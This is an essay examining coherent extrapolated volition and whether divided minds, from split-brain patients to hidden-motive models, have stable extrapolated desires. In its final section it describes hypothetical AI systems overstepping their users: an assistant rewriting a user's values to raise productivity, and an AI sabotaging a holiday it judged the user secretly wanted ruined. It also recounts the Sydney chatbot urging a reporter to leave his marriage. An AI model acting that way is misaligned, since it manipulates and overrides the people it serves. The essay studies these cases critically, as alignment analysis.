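# Extrapolated volition and whether a divided mind has converged desires

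## Extrapolated volition and divided minds

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the person they wished to be. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it as the starting point for a goal to give a very powerful AI. He worried that people's stated wishes often rest on mistakes, and that such an AI could do great harm by granting them to the letter.

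The definition seems to assume that each person has a single set of wants to extrapolate. On some accounts, however, a mind is a cluster of partly independent parts whose desires conflict, and what one part wants may depend on what the others want or get. It is then unclear whether more knowledge and thought would leave the person with settled desires, and whether those desires could settle in only one way.

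### Decision and volition

Yudkowsky's first example is a man named Fred, who faces two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but in a plain sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in that sense his volition.

Yudkowsky describes in several ways what would go wrong if a helper simply handed Fred box A. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it. He would regret not choosing box B, and he would have had no regrets if he had chosen it. He wanted the box with the diamond, and named box A only because he guessed the diamond was there. If he had known it was in box B, he would have asked for that box. These descriptions all favor box B here, but they need not agree in general, since a person with conflicting desires might regret taking either box.

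Extrapolation takes a description of a mind and returns its volition. In the example of the boxes, this step is so short that nobody notices it. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and asks what Fred would want the code of a benevolent AI to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and different possible future Freds would write different programs. Even so, the present Fred has relevant wishes. For example, he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a solar system or a paperclip is.

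A procedure called "extrapolation" extrapolates Fred's wishes only if something connects its output to Fred. Yudkowsky's joke example of one that fails this test replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes from the waving of the leaves. In the boxes case, the connection is clearly that Fred himself would accept the correction at once.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopedia article on the proposal, lists three directions for extrapolating a person: more knowledge of facts, consideration of more arguments, and more self-knowledge together with some increase in self-control. The article notes in a parenthesis that self-control raises the question of which parts of the self should control which others. This question hardly matters for someone without serious inner conflict, but it may be most of the problem for a divided person, because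 giving one part more control already favors that part over the others.

### The 2004 proposal

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what the extrapolated volitions of humankind have in common. He defines it in a series of short clauses, which he calls poetic, and then explains each one.

"Knew more" covers Fred's mistake about the boxes. "Thought faster" also covers thinking better, such as finding a much simpler plan for the same end after another week of thought. "Were more the people we wished we were" covers what people want their own desires to be. Yudkowsky holds that everyone has parts of themselves they would change if they could. Fred, for example, has a hatred he would like to outgrow. "Had grown up farther together" means extrapolating a person among other people instead of in isolation, because other people shape what anyone comes to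 want.

The remaining clauses concern which results the AI may use. If humanity's future depends on decisions that people have not yet made, the AI should keep the options open and wait. If people's wishes interfere with one another, it should hold back. It should leave out of a person's volition any desire that person would not want included, and it may rewrite the extrapolation procedure itself if people would want that.

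Yudkowsky also names three quantities that make a volition less safe to act on. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them, but they remain useful.

Spread is unpredictability in what the extrapolated person would want. Someone torn between living in Detroit and in Salt Lake City has spread on that question. The wish to be a better person can reduce the spread, if a nicer version of the same person would predictably move to Australia. It can also increase the spread, because someone who has not settled what kind of person to become will also be uncertain about every later choice that depends on that decision.

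Muddle is self-contradiction in a volition, such as wanting a banana only when one lacks it.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the present person. The person's actual decision is at distance zero. At short distance, the person would readily agree once told. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous.

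In the paper's first account of how an AI should use these quantities, as any of the three grows, the case for making something happen weakens faster than the case for preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake. If spread and muddle together grow too large, the AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

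Later in the same paper he partly retracted this. He now thought that rules about how much agreement justifies how much action belong to a pleasant world that people might choose, and that the starting procedure should include them only if they do not make it too hard to change. He finally describes CEV as an initial procedure for finding out what arrangement people want. The answer might be another way of extrapolating volitions, a legislature, a constitution, or something other than an AI. The programmers therefore need a starting point good enough to find this out, which is still a lot to require, though less than a correct theory of what people want.

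### Agreement between people and agreement within one

In the 2004 paper, the word "coherent" in "coherent extrapolated volition" mainly describes agreement between people, rather than whether one person's extrapolated desires fit together. Coherence rises as more people's volitions actively agree and falls as more actively disagree. It also depends on the strength of their preferences, so a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Yudkowsky counts agreement only between volitions that are free of muddle and spread on the point in question.

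The procedure doesn't force people to agree. Yudkowsky expects more agreement than exists today, since many quarrels rest on errors of fact or on impulses that people would rather not have, but he accepts that humanity might turn out to want nothing in particular. According to Arbital, the AI should act only where people's extrapolated desires largely agree. If nearly everyone, once extrapolated, would want not to be made into paperclips, but their tastes in pizza toppings still varied, the AI should prevent the first outcome and leave the choice of toppings alone.

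This kind of filter needs a volition from each person as input. If a person consists of parts that want different things, the question CEV raises about humankind also arises within that person, and the 2004 paper gives no separate rule for it. One obvious approach is to count the inner conflict as muddle, which gives a divided person less weight against everybody else. Another is to apply the filter within the person too, and act only on what all the parts agree on.

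Leaving a disagreement alone is harder within one mind than between people. Two friends who disagree about toppings can order two pizzas, but two parts of one mind share a body, a bank account and a working life. If their disagreement is left unresolved, whichever part is stronger at the time often decides.

Yudkowsky asks what counts as an individual, using infants, chimpanzees and people with Alzheimer's disease as examples. He proposes starting with the billions of existing humans and letting their combined volition decide whom else to include. This answer specifies whose volition to include, but not what volition to attribute to a human whose parts disagree.

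Elsewhere in the paper he pictures human motivation as a sum of several hundred drives, written U1 to U245. Each U is a piece of a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that an agent acts as if it were maximising. He adds that human psychology does not really run on utility functions. If the drives did add up on a common scale with fixed weights, the sum would be a single ranking and the person would want whatever came top, so there would be no divided mind to worry about. Addition is one example of an aggregation rule, which turns the desires of several parts into one ranking or choice. A divided mind is a problem when it has no such rule already built in, or when its parts disagree about which rule to use.

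### Patient P.S.

Real cases of two sets of desires in one head are hard to establish. The best known candidates are split-brain patients. Surgeons have cut their corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres between the two halves of the brain, to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. The neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued that such a patient has two minds only if each half of the brain has its own system for valuing events and setting goals and priorities.

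LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, tried to apply that test to a boy they call P.S., who had the operation in January 1976. In most people only the left hemisphere can produce language, so the right hemisphere cannot answer questions. P.S.'s right hemisphere could not control speech, but, unusually, it understood words and he could use it to spell.

The experimenters had him fix his eyes on a dot in the center of a screen. They asked a question aloud with the key word missing, then flashed that word to the left of the dot for 100 to 150 milliseconds, too briefly for him to move his eyes, so it reached only the right hemisphere. He answered with Scrabble letters, mostly using his left hand. On each of these trials he could not say the flashed word aloud, which is the evidence that the left hemisphere had not seen it.

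He spelled "Paul" when asked "Who are you?", "Liz" when asked for his favourite girl, and "car" when asked for his favourite hobby. When asked which job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race". Yet he had often said aloud that he was going to be a draftsman. When the experimenters asked him the question in the ordinary way shortly after the session, he answered, "Oh, be a draftsman, I guess."

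LeDoux and colleagues also had P.S. rate words separately with each hemisphere. In an early session, he rated sixteen words on a seven-point scale from good to bad, and the right hemisphere's ratings were consistently closer to "bad". About a month later, he rated how much he liked sixteen words of personal importance on a five-point scale. The two hemispheres' ratings were the same for twelve words and differed by more than one point only for "dope". P.S. was calm on a day when the two sets of ratings agreed and hard to manage on a day when they did not. The researchers concluded that each hemisphere had its own way of assigning value.

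That is probably the right reading of the ratings, but it is only limited evidence for two sets of desires. The career conflict rests on a single spelled answer. "Drafting" was also one of the words in the later test, where the two ratings were only one point apart, so the right hemisphere's answer does not seem to reflect a dislike of drafting. A passing mood could explain the difference between the two rating sessions. LeDoux and colleagues warn that so much language in a right hemisphere is rare, and that P.S. shows what can exist without showing what is normal.

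Both of P.S.'s answers are decisions in Yudkowsky's sense, not volitions. If P.S. knew more about both jobs, and each hemisphere knew what the other preferred, he might want a job that combined them, such as drawing racing cars, or he might still want two incompatible things. The experiment could not show which, and conflict between present desires does not by itself show conflict between extrapolated ones.

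### Later work on split brains

Later researchers have disputed whether the operation produces two minds. The classical findings come from sight and touch. *Split-Brain*, a joint review from 2020, describes a patient named Joe. After the word "Texas" appeared in his left visual field, he drew a cowboy hat with his left hand but had no idea why.

In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) tested two patients at length. The patients could not compare shapes shown on opposite sides of the visual field, so their perception was divided. But they could report that something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, where it was, and often what it was, equally well with the left hand, the right hand or speech. This held even on trials where they were highly confident. Pinto and colleagues took the results to mean that the surgery splits perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

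Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) replied that cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere picks up the other's answer from an outward sign such as a small movement, could produce the same results without a single mind in charge. Discover reports that Pinto and colleagues' own paper raises another possibility, that the two patients' brains may have partly reconnected in the decades since their operations. Later work has still supported unity. *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) describes a patient, DDC, whose matching of shapes across the two sides seemed split when it was automatic but unified when the task forced him to be deliberate.

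The newest patients look more like the classical ones. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three people with a fully cut callosum, all within three years of surgery. When an experimenter touched a finger of one patient, TJ, she indicated the spot with the same hand in all 26 trials, but indicated the matching spot with the other hand in only 4 of 30. When they put an object in her left hand and asked her to name it, she insisted that she felt nothing there. A fourth patient, BT, who had kept about one centimetre of callosum at the back, showed no disconnection on any task. Santander and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, got a matching result from brain imaging of the same group.

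Bekir and colleagues count this as evidence against Pinto. But there were few trials, sometimes only three or four per condition, and results from patients tested within three years cannot rule out that brains reconnect over decades. The tests also covered only seeing, touching, naming, gesturing and arranging blocks, not what either hemisphere wanted. The dispute therefore changes little about P.S.'s two careers, which remain a suggestive single case, as they were in 1977.

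BT's result bears on the "knew more" part of extrapolation, which for a split-brain patient presumably includes giving each hemisphere what the other knows. The result suggests that a very thin connection can be enough to pool perceptions. It might not pool preferences, since two people can share all their information and still want different jobs.

### Parts that are agents and parts that are descriptions

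A part, or subagent, is a component of a mind that can usefully be described as having desires of its own. This description can be useful in very different cases, and most discussion of inner parts is unrelated to surgery.

Kaj Sotala (2019), in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, models ordinary people as collections of subagents with different goals and no clear hierarchy among them. He uses the model to explain akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment. For example, a man reaches for his phone whenever he is bored, although he believes that letting his mind wander would do him more good. The model draws on a theory of the basal ganglia, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions. According to this theory, various brain systems send in bids for and against an action, and a winning bid suppresses its rivals. If a threat appears while a hungry person is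 eating, the bid to run grows strong enough to suppress the bid to eat. The phone habit keeps winning because it has been rewarding many times, whereas the benefits of letting his mind wander are still uncertain.

Sotala says that calling the habit a subagent is a drastic simplification. The habit is a neural pattern that responds to boredom by producing an urge to look at the phone. Describing it as having desires lets us predict fairly well when it will win or lose a contest for control, but extrapolation requires more than that. There may be a fact about what P.S.'s right hemisphere would choose if it learned how racing drivers live, because it can take in a question and produce an answer that nobody supplied. It is doubtful that there is any fact about what a phone habit would want after hearing the arguments. When the person with the habit learns more, that person changes, and the habit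 gets stronger or weaker as a result.

Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, which Sotala quotes at length, gives an intermediate case. Minsky was getting sleepy while working on a problem, and kept himself awake by imagining that a rival was about to solve it. He describes this as an agency for Work exploiting Anger to stop Sleep. The description fits what happened and explains why he needed a fantasy, because a mind in which Work could simply switch off Sleep would soon wear out its body. But it doesn't follow that Sleep has opinions about how a life should go.

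If the parts of a divided mind are agents, each can have its own volition, and some rule has to combine them. Sotala notes that many ways of combining the preferences of several agents fail to produce a consistent ranking, so the difficulty here is real. If the parts are only a way of describing behaviour, the theorist chooses where to divide the mind, and a result that changes when Anger is split into two parts reflects that choice rather than the person. Most human cases probably lie between these extremes, so the number of parties to the conflict may itself be uncertain.

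### Fixed points and three questions about them

Desires "settle" if repeated extrapolation brings them to a steady state. Yudkowsky describes this process in reply to a reader who asks why the AI should not simply follow the wisest people. The AI cannot start with the definition of wisdom a person would choose if they were wiser, because it does not yet have a definition of "wiser". It can start with the definition they would choose if they knew more and thought faster, then work out what definition that improved person would choose, and so on, keeping track of the growing distance. Yudkowsky says this process can "iterate into a steady state".

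Mathematicians call such a state a fixed point, meaning an input that a procedure returns unchanged. Suppose a woman wants to spend 10 hours a week alone, and each round of reflection changes that number from x to 3 + x/2. The number falls to 8, then 7, 6.5, 6.25 and so on, approaching 6. The fixed point is 6, because 3 + 6/2 = 6.

An equilibrium of desire is the same thing for a whole mind: a set of desires, or of weights on its parts, that further extrapolation leaves unchanged. Convergence means that repeated extrapolation actually approaches an equilibrium from where the mind starts. (This is narrower than the clause in CEV about extrapolation that "converges rather than diverges", which concerns how predictable the outcome is.)

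A claim that a mind has converged desires can then fail at three points, and the example of the woman's hours illustrates all three.

An equilibrium may not exist. Suppose each round of reflection changes any figure below 6 to 12, and any figure of 6 or more to 0. No figure stays the same after a round, so she can't settle on one, however long she thinks.

The equilibrium may not be unique. Suppose each round doubles the distance between her weekly hours to herself and 6, within limits of 0 and 12. If she starts at 7, she moves to 8, 10 and then 12, where she stays. If she starts at 5, she moves to 4, 2 and then 0, where she also stays. If she starts at exactly 6, she never moves. All three figures are therefore equilibria, and a small difference in her mood on the first day decides whether she ends up with twelve hours a week to herself or none. Similarly, if P.S.'s extrapolation led to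 drafting when it began from one hemisphere's answer and to racing when it began from the other's, whoever chose the starting point would have chosen his career.

Reflection may never reach a fixed point even when one exists. Suppose each round replaces x with 12 − x. The only fixed point is again 6, but if she starts at 10, she alternates between 10 and 2 forever. An AI with a description of her mind could easily solve the equation and arrange her week around 6 hours. Her own reflection would never have brought her there, so showing that 6 hours is what she wants would take further argument.

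## A person with a motive hidden from himself

P.S. had an unusual brain, but people with ordinary brains also act on motives they could not name. Learning which box holds the diamond helps Fred get something he already knew he wanted. But if he learns that he has a hidden motive, he may not want to act on it or even to have it. An extrapolation procedure then has to determine whether the motive counts as something he wants.

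### Fred and Steve

In Yudkowsky's easy version of the case, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder a man named Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Killing Steve on Fred's behalf would plainly not help Fred. In the harder version, Fred decides to kill Steve. When asked why, he says that Steve hurts other people and needs to be stopped.

Yudkowsky then imagines looking into Fred's mind. Fred hates Steve, and his talk of protecting others is a rationalization. But Fred also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Yudkowsky stipulates that this hope, unlike Fred's request for box A, does not rest on a mistake. Fred's wish to be free of hatred grows stronger over the years, even after he stops believing in celestial beings, which are a myth among his people. A Fred with less hatred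 would also reject the plan to kill Steve and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the decision to kill Steve out of Fred's volition.

More knowledge about Steve would not have been enough. If Fred learned that Steve hurts nobody, he would lose his stated reason, but he would still hate Steve and could find another reason. The clause "were more the people we wished we were" allows the procedure to reduce the hatred itself, because Fred wishes he did not have it. If that wish had faded along with the celestial beings, the clause would give no reason to reduce the hatred. If Fred were proud of hating Steve, his volition might include killing him, and only everybody else's volitions could then protect Steve.

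Yudkowsky classes this as a medium-distance volition, and he thinks human helpers should not act on volitions at that distance. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's volitions and too fond of interfering. He thinks a very powerful AI needs different precautions, since a genie that warned Fred about a fatal wish and then granted it would be little better than a bullet. He also suspects that if people routinely edited their own minds, Fred's regret about the murder plan would seem as ordinary as his regret about box A.

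### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a general account of disowned desires in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which Gary Watson (1982) reprinted in the collection *Free Will*. Frankfurt separates first-order desires about what to do, such as wanting a drink, from second-order desires about which desires to have, such as wanting not to want the drink.

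Some second-order desires have little to do with how a person wants to act. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand it, but has no wish to take the drug. Frankfurt is more interested in cases where someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act. He calls this second-order desire a "second-order volition". The person has it now, so it is not a volition in Yudkowsky's sense, and "endorsement" is a less confusing word for it.

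Frankfurt compares two addicts who have the same craving and always give in to it. One hates his addiction and struggles against it. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, does not care which of his desires he acts on. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain, so both desires are literally his. But Frankfurt thinks that by endorsing the desire to refrain, the addict makes it more truly his own and distances himself from the craving. This is why he can sensibly say that the craving moves him against his will.

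Fred is like the unwilling addict, except that the addict knows about his craving. Frankfurt allows that people can be unaware of a desire, or believe falsely that they don't have it. But Fred can hardly reject a particular hatred he has never noticed. He has only a general principle about hatred, so the procedure needs to make him aware of his own hatred before checking whether he endorses it.

Watson (1975) asked in *Free Agency* why endorsement should carry special authority. A second-order desire is still only a desire, so adding one to a conflict just increases the number of competing desires. Suppose Fred wants to be rid of his hatred but also wants to keep it, because he thinks a man who can't hate is weak. Both of these desires are second-order, so their order doesn't show which one represents what he really wants. A third-order desire could favor one of them, but the same question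 arises about that desire.

Frankfurt anticipated this regress in his 1971 paper, replying that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question. Watson found this arbitrary, because stopping at one order does not explain why that order is special. And if decisive commitment is what matters, a person could commit himself directly to a course of action, and the higher orders would be unnecessary.

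Frankfurt later added the ideas of wholeheartedness and satisfaction, but Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, doubts that they solve the problem. In a 1987 essay, Frankfurt compared the person to someone checking a sum, who can reasonably stop once he is confident that another check would give the same answer. The person then stops at something like a fixed point, which seems a good answer to the charge that stopping is arbitrary.

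A stopping point doesn't help if somebody else has arranged it for the person. In his introduction to the 1982 collection, Watson asked whether the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from birth, might have perfectly effective second-order desires. He conceded in a footnote that his own theory has the same problem.

That theory distinguishes what people value from what they merely want. A person's values are the principles and ends that he would say, when calm and not deceiving himself, make up a good and defensible life. Watson gives the example of a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player thinks doing this has no value at all, rather than a little value that other considerations outweigh. Fred's hatred seems to be like this desire, so Watson and Frankfurt would both side with Fred's principle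 against it.

### Huckleberry Finn

Fred's case is easy to accept partly because the desire he disowns is murderous. In Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, the hero disowns his best desire. Huck, a boy from a slaveholding town, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, so he sets out in a canoe to turn him in. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is white or black, Huck can't go through with it and says he is white. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong and decides it is no use trying to learn to do right.

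In "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett described this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Huck can give reasons for turning Jim in and none for protecting him, and he never concludes that slavery is wrong. Bennett concluded that people should be willing to revise their principles in light of their sympathies. Nomy Arpaly went further in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). On her reading, Huck has spent enough time with Jim to notice that Jim is a person like himself, and he responds to this when he lies to the men, even though he can't state it as a reason. She thinks he deserves moral credit for the lie.

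On Frankfurt's account, Huck seems to be like the unwilling addict, with sympathy in place of the craving. Watson's account might do a little better, because it excludes from a person's values any attitude that comes only from upbringing, such as an aversion to divorce that persists in someone who no longer sees any justification for staying married. But Huck does think returning Jim is justified. He has learned a false justification, and he would probably repeat it in a cool moment.

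On a simple reading of Yudkowsky's clause, Huck wishes he were a boy who did what he thinks is right, so the procedure removes his sympathy and Jim goes back to slavery. The "knew more" clause may prevent this. Huck's conscience rests on beliefs about property, God and Jim, and if he corrected them, he would probably no longer want to lose his sympathy. Fred, by contrast, would still want to be rid of his hatred after correcting his beliefs.

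Yudkowsky's procedure checks whether a person wants a desire included in his volition before extrapolating that volition. If the present Huck decides what to include, his sympathy is excluded before he learns anything, and without it he might learn every fact about Jim's life and remain unmoved. If Huck learns first, his sympathy can affect how he interprets the facts. Yudkowsky checks Fred's wish against years of later growth, which suggests that learning should come first, but the short definition of CEV doesn't specify an order. Huck may therefore have two extrapolated volitions, one for each order.

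If anyone with enough knowledge would see that slavery is wrong, both orders should lead to the same result. Someone who doubts this needs a reason to prefer one order. We have good reason to want the order that sets Jim free, but that is not evidence about what Huck wants.

### A hidden part that rewrites the conscious one

Huck got his conscience from his town, but Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009) describes a toy agent in which one part of the mind conditions another. Dai offered the agent as a test case. Anyone who proposes a procedure for extrapolating human preferences can ask what it would return for this agent and whether the result seems right.

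The agent has a hidden part, which stands for the unconscious, and a conscious part. The hidden part wants health, sex, status and power, and these wants never change. It can't move the body, but it can reward the conscious part with pleasure, punish it with pain, and directly change some of the things the conscious part wants for their own sake. The conscious part controls speech and action and normally knows nothing about the hidden part or its influence. It wants pleasure, the absence of pain, and whatever else the hidden part has made it want.

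Dai's example, written with Bertrand Russell in mind, is a number theorist. The hidden part of his mind made him obsessed with number theory because mathematics was a way to gain status. When circumstances change, he has a sudden revelation that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that he should go into politics and philanthropy.

The model explains why such a man can honestly say he loves mathematics for its own sake, because the part of him that speaks knows of no other motive. It also explains how he can sincerely seek power for altruistic reasons and then lose his altruism once he has power. Dai sees three ways to extract preferences from this agent.

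Suppose first that we treat the agent as one individual. The hidden part's wants are then the real ones, and the conscious part is like a subroutine with an assigned subgoal. Extrapolation at least gives a stable result, since it returns health, sex, status and power both before and after the mathematician's conversion. An AI acting on this would help him prove theorems or win elections only while that was the best way to get those four things. Dai objects that only the conscious part is supposed to be conscious, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. The conscious part is also in charge from day to day and might even win outright, for example by building an altruistic AI and switching it on before the hidden part had time to delete the altruism.

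If only the conscious part's desires count, extrapolation returns pleasure and the avoidance of pain both before and after the conversion, along with number theory before it and politics and philanthropy after it. Dai objects that the result depends on when and in what circumstances someone extracts the desires, and that this randomness seems wrong. A commenter asked why randomness should matter, since people know that chance influenced whom they fell in love with and still want that person. This is a good reply for desires that last, but it is weaker for the mathematician because he will soon regard the earlier result as a waste of his life.

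Another commenter imagined applying the same option to a boy. If his conscious part had the final say, he would always love sweets and video games and think girls are icky. Growing up therefore seems to involve some rewriting by the hidden part. Someone who took the boy's side replied that they were glad to have adult values, but that the change had been "tantamount to death" for the child of fifteen years earlier. The disagreement matters for extrapolation generally, because extrapolating what a person would want if they "thought longer" relies on the assumption that desires mostly improve over time, and some of the change in Dai's agent is just a response to a new opportunity for status.

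The remaining option is a compromise between the two parts, as if they were separate people. Dai associated this view with the economist Robin Hanson and said he wasn't sure he understood the rationale. The result depends on the terms of the compromise, which bargaining theory studies mathematically. The mathematician might get a career in number theory prominent enough that the hidden part had no reason to rewrite him. After the conversion, the compromise might instead be a public career that did some good.

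One commenter reasoned that the hidden part adjusts values slowly and imprecisely, and the conscious part can't anticipate the changes, so the conscious part could hold values that need less adjustment. The drawback is that hypocrisy, the gap between the two parts' values, often helps a person persuade others to associate with them. Dai accepted this for everyday life, but asked whether the conscious part would still owe the hidden part anything if the conscious part could take over completely. The commenter found such a takeover hard to imagine, since neither part could function without the other unless someone redesigned the whole mind.

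Yudkowsky handled Fred by asking whether the conscious part endorses the hidden part's motives. None of these options includes that step. A commenter asked what would happen if someone told the conscious part about the hidden part and asked it what should be done. Dai replied that he didn't know and that this was one of his own questions. The mathematician might well disown his wish for status, but he would judge it by values that the hidden part created, so his verdict would be no more independent than that of a *Brave New World* citizen.

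A definition of the extrapolation must also specify whether the hidden part keeps changing his values while he learns and reflects. If it does, his extrapolated desires will follow whatever brings status in the imagined circumstances, and they may never settle. Otherwise they may settle, but the result could depend on which values he held when the extrapolation began.

Several commenters denied that people contain anything like the hidden part. One pointed out that if a real unconscious could withhold pain whenever pain served no purpose, torture would not hurt. Another argued that pleasure, pain and subtle influences steer us, but that no planner with coherent goals directs them. Evolution left us mechanisms that made sense in the ancestral environment but make surprisingly little outside it. This commenter felt no more obliged to treat those influences as a person than to treat the cerebellum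 as one.

Dai replied that he meant the unconscious mind, not evolution, and that in his model the unconscious has stable and consistent preferences. That is a fair description of the model, but the stability is an assumption. If real unconscious motives are more like the phone habit in Sotala's account of akrasia, they don't form a constant set of wants, and extrapolating the agent as a whole loses its main appeal.

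One commenter in the same discussion argued that CEV works only to the extent that a person's desires can be separated from their beliefs, and that some people's identities are so entangled with false beliefs that there is no unique correct way to extrapolate them. Another replied that the extrapolation procedure should make this separation, and that it is a mistake to look for a clean one in the person. That may be right, but two procedures could separate the same person's desires and beliefs differently, and there would still be no unique answer until someone chose between them.

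### A conscious part that only does the talking

Dai's model leaves out akrasia, because the conscious part controls action and pursues whatever it currently wants. Scott Alexander's *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents* (2010) changes the model to include akrasia by letting the hidden part control what the person does, while the conscious part mainly controls what the person says.

Alexander compares the conscious part to a public relations agency. People who openly pursued sex and status would win few friends, and most people are bad liars, so it helps to have a part that sincerely believes in love, compassion and honor and does all the talking. But if nobody saw the person act on these ideals, other people would stop believing in them, and eventually so would the conscious part. The hidden part therefore allows just enough good behaviour to keep everyone convinced. A man in love with a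 woman who admires environmentalists might give a few dollars to the World Wildlife Fund, but perhaps not a thousand.

Alexander once crossed the street to avoid a beggar. This puzzled him, since either he wanted beggars to have his money or he didn't. In his model, the detour makes sense for the hidden part. If the beggar had asked, Alexander would have had to give up either some money or some of his belief that he was compassionate. He kept both by crossing the street, as long as he didn't think about what he was doing. After thinking about it, he thought he was unlikely to do it again.

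Commenters offered simpler explanations. One said that people avoid beggars because they dislike awkward situations, which is also why they don't answer calls from telemarketers. Another, JanetK, rejected the division of the mind. JanetK claimed to have a single mind, to be aware of only some of its activity, and saw akrasia as showing only that people are sometimes conflicted. A third, timtyler, argued that consciousness contains whatever a person needs to reflect on, and that public relations is only one of its uses. For example, someone reading a book stops noticing background noise, which has little to do with impressing anybody. Alexander answered that he knew of no other model that tried to explain mental conflict comprehensively, and conceded that his own was "obviously crazy".

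These objections seem strong against the claim that consciousness exists for the sake of public relations. They are weaker against the narrower claim that people sometimes avoid noticing what they are doing, and the beggar example depends only on that narrower claim.

Dai sides with the conscious part partly because it runs the person's life, but he loses that reason if Alexander is right that it doesn't control action. The beggar example also suggests that self-knowledge can shift power between the parts. Before Alexander noticed the trick, his hidden part could protect both his money and his self-image, and afterwards it could not. Extrapolation under "knew more" would then favor the ideals people profess, even if no one had asked whether it should. That is a good result for Fred, but more self-knowledge without more knowledge of the world could make things worse for Huck, because he would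 see more clearly how often his sympathy keeps him from following his conscience.

### Many parts and an aggregation rule

Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) gave a more general model in *The self-unalignment problem*. In their model, a person consists of parts, p1 to pn, that have different goals. Some parts are usefully described as agents and some are not. The parts share one model of the world, and an aggregation rule, Σ, uses it to turn what the parts want into actions.

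An AI that tries to do what this person wants could aim at the output of Σ, at what the individual parts want, or at the output of a better, Pareto-optimal rule, under which no part could get more without another getting less. Kulveit and Hadshar ask whether the person would count as aligned with himself under each definition of alignment. For most existing definitions, they think the answer is either unclear or clearly no.

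Their model assumes that an agent's parts share a model of the world, a simplification that matters for hidden motives. The parts of Dai's agent don't share one, because the conscious part doesn't know that the hidden part exists. An AI dealing with such an agent would have to decide what each part should learn about the others as well as how to combine their desires.

Kulveit and Hadshar find three approaches to self-unalignment in existing proposals, most of them implicit. One is to align the AI with the output of Σ. This systematically neglects some of the parts, much as voting represents people's preferences imperfectly. It may also be unstable, because a capable AI will learn how the parts and Σ work and may try to win approval by changing them. For example, a user asks an assistant to make him more productive at work, and it makes him stop caring about the friends, family, sports and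 art that also take his attention, though it may understand that he doesn't really want this. Like the hidden part Dai describes, the assistant rewrites the user's values, in this case to serve a goal he gave it.

An AI could instead align with the parts. It would learn what each part wants and replace Σ with something better, such as efficient bargaining or much longer deliberation. But this can override the way the person actually makes decisions. In Kulveit and Hadshar's example, someone asks an AI for help choosing a holiday with her partner. The AI simulates years of her internal dialogue and concludes that she stays with him only because she is afraid of living alone, and that she really wants to break up. It then books a horrible place so that they will quarrel.

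The AI might be right about what she would want after all that thought. Fred's volition also contradicts his decision, but he already holds a principle against killing from hatred, and nothing in the example suggests that she has a similar wish about her fear. Her extrapolated wish is a long way from her request. By Yudkowsky's first account of distance, that is a reason for the AI to be slow to make something happen, such as wrecking her holiday.

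The last approach in the classification is to train a large model to represent the whole system, including the parts, Σ and the person's beliefs. Kulveit and Hadshar assume that in most cases the next step is to give this whole system more computing power. They object that the model may learn best whatever is easiest to represent, and that the parts may not grow in proportion. If the mathematician's wish for status were easier to represent than his love of number theory, the enlarged system might pursue mostly status. The result could depend more on how the training went than on what he originally wanted.

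Kulveit and Hadshar illustrate the ambiguity with Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that declared its love for a New York Times reporter and tried to persuade him to leave his marriage. He presumably wanted to stay with his wife, but he also wanted a shocking story, as an intelligent reader could have guessed from his questions, and he got one. Kulveit and Hadshar argue that if designers have no explicit account of how an AI should treat a divided person, almost any behaviour counts as aligned under some definition. They do not claim that Sydney was really aligned.

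Kulveit and Hadshar also consider several partial solutions. One is for an AI to take account of meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how to combine them. They think that naive versions of this only move the conflict up a level, where there may be many fixed points. Their objection is close to Watson's objection to Frankfurt.

The parts could also bargain with more computing power, but nobody knows how that would change their relative strength. Kulveit and Hadshar cite Andrew Critch's theorem that when players with different beliefs share a machine, a Pareto-optimal policy must tend, over time, to give priority to the player whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. They find this "somewhat cruel", because a part could lose its values just for having a worse model of the world. Dai's conscious part, which doesn't know why its own interests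 change, would probably lose in such an arrangement.

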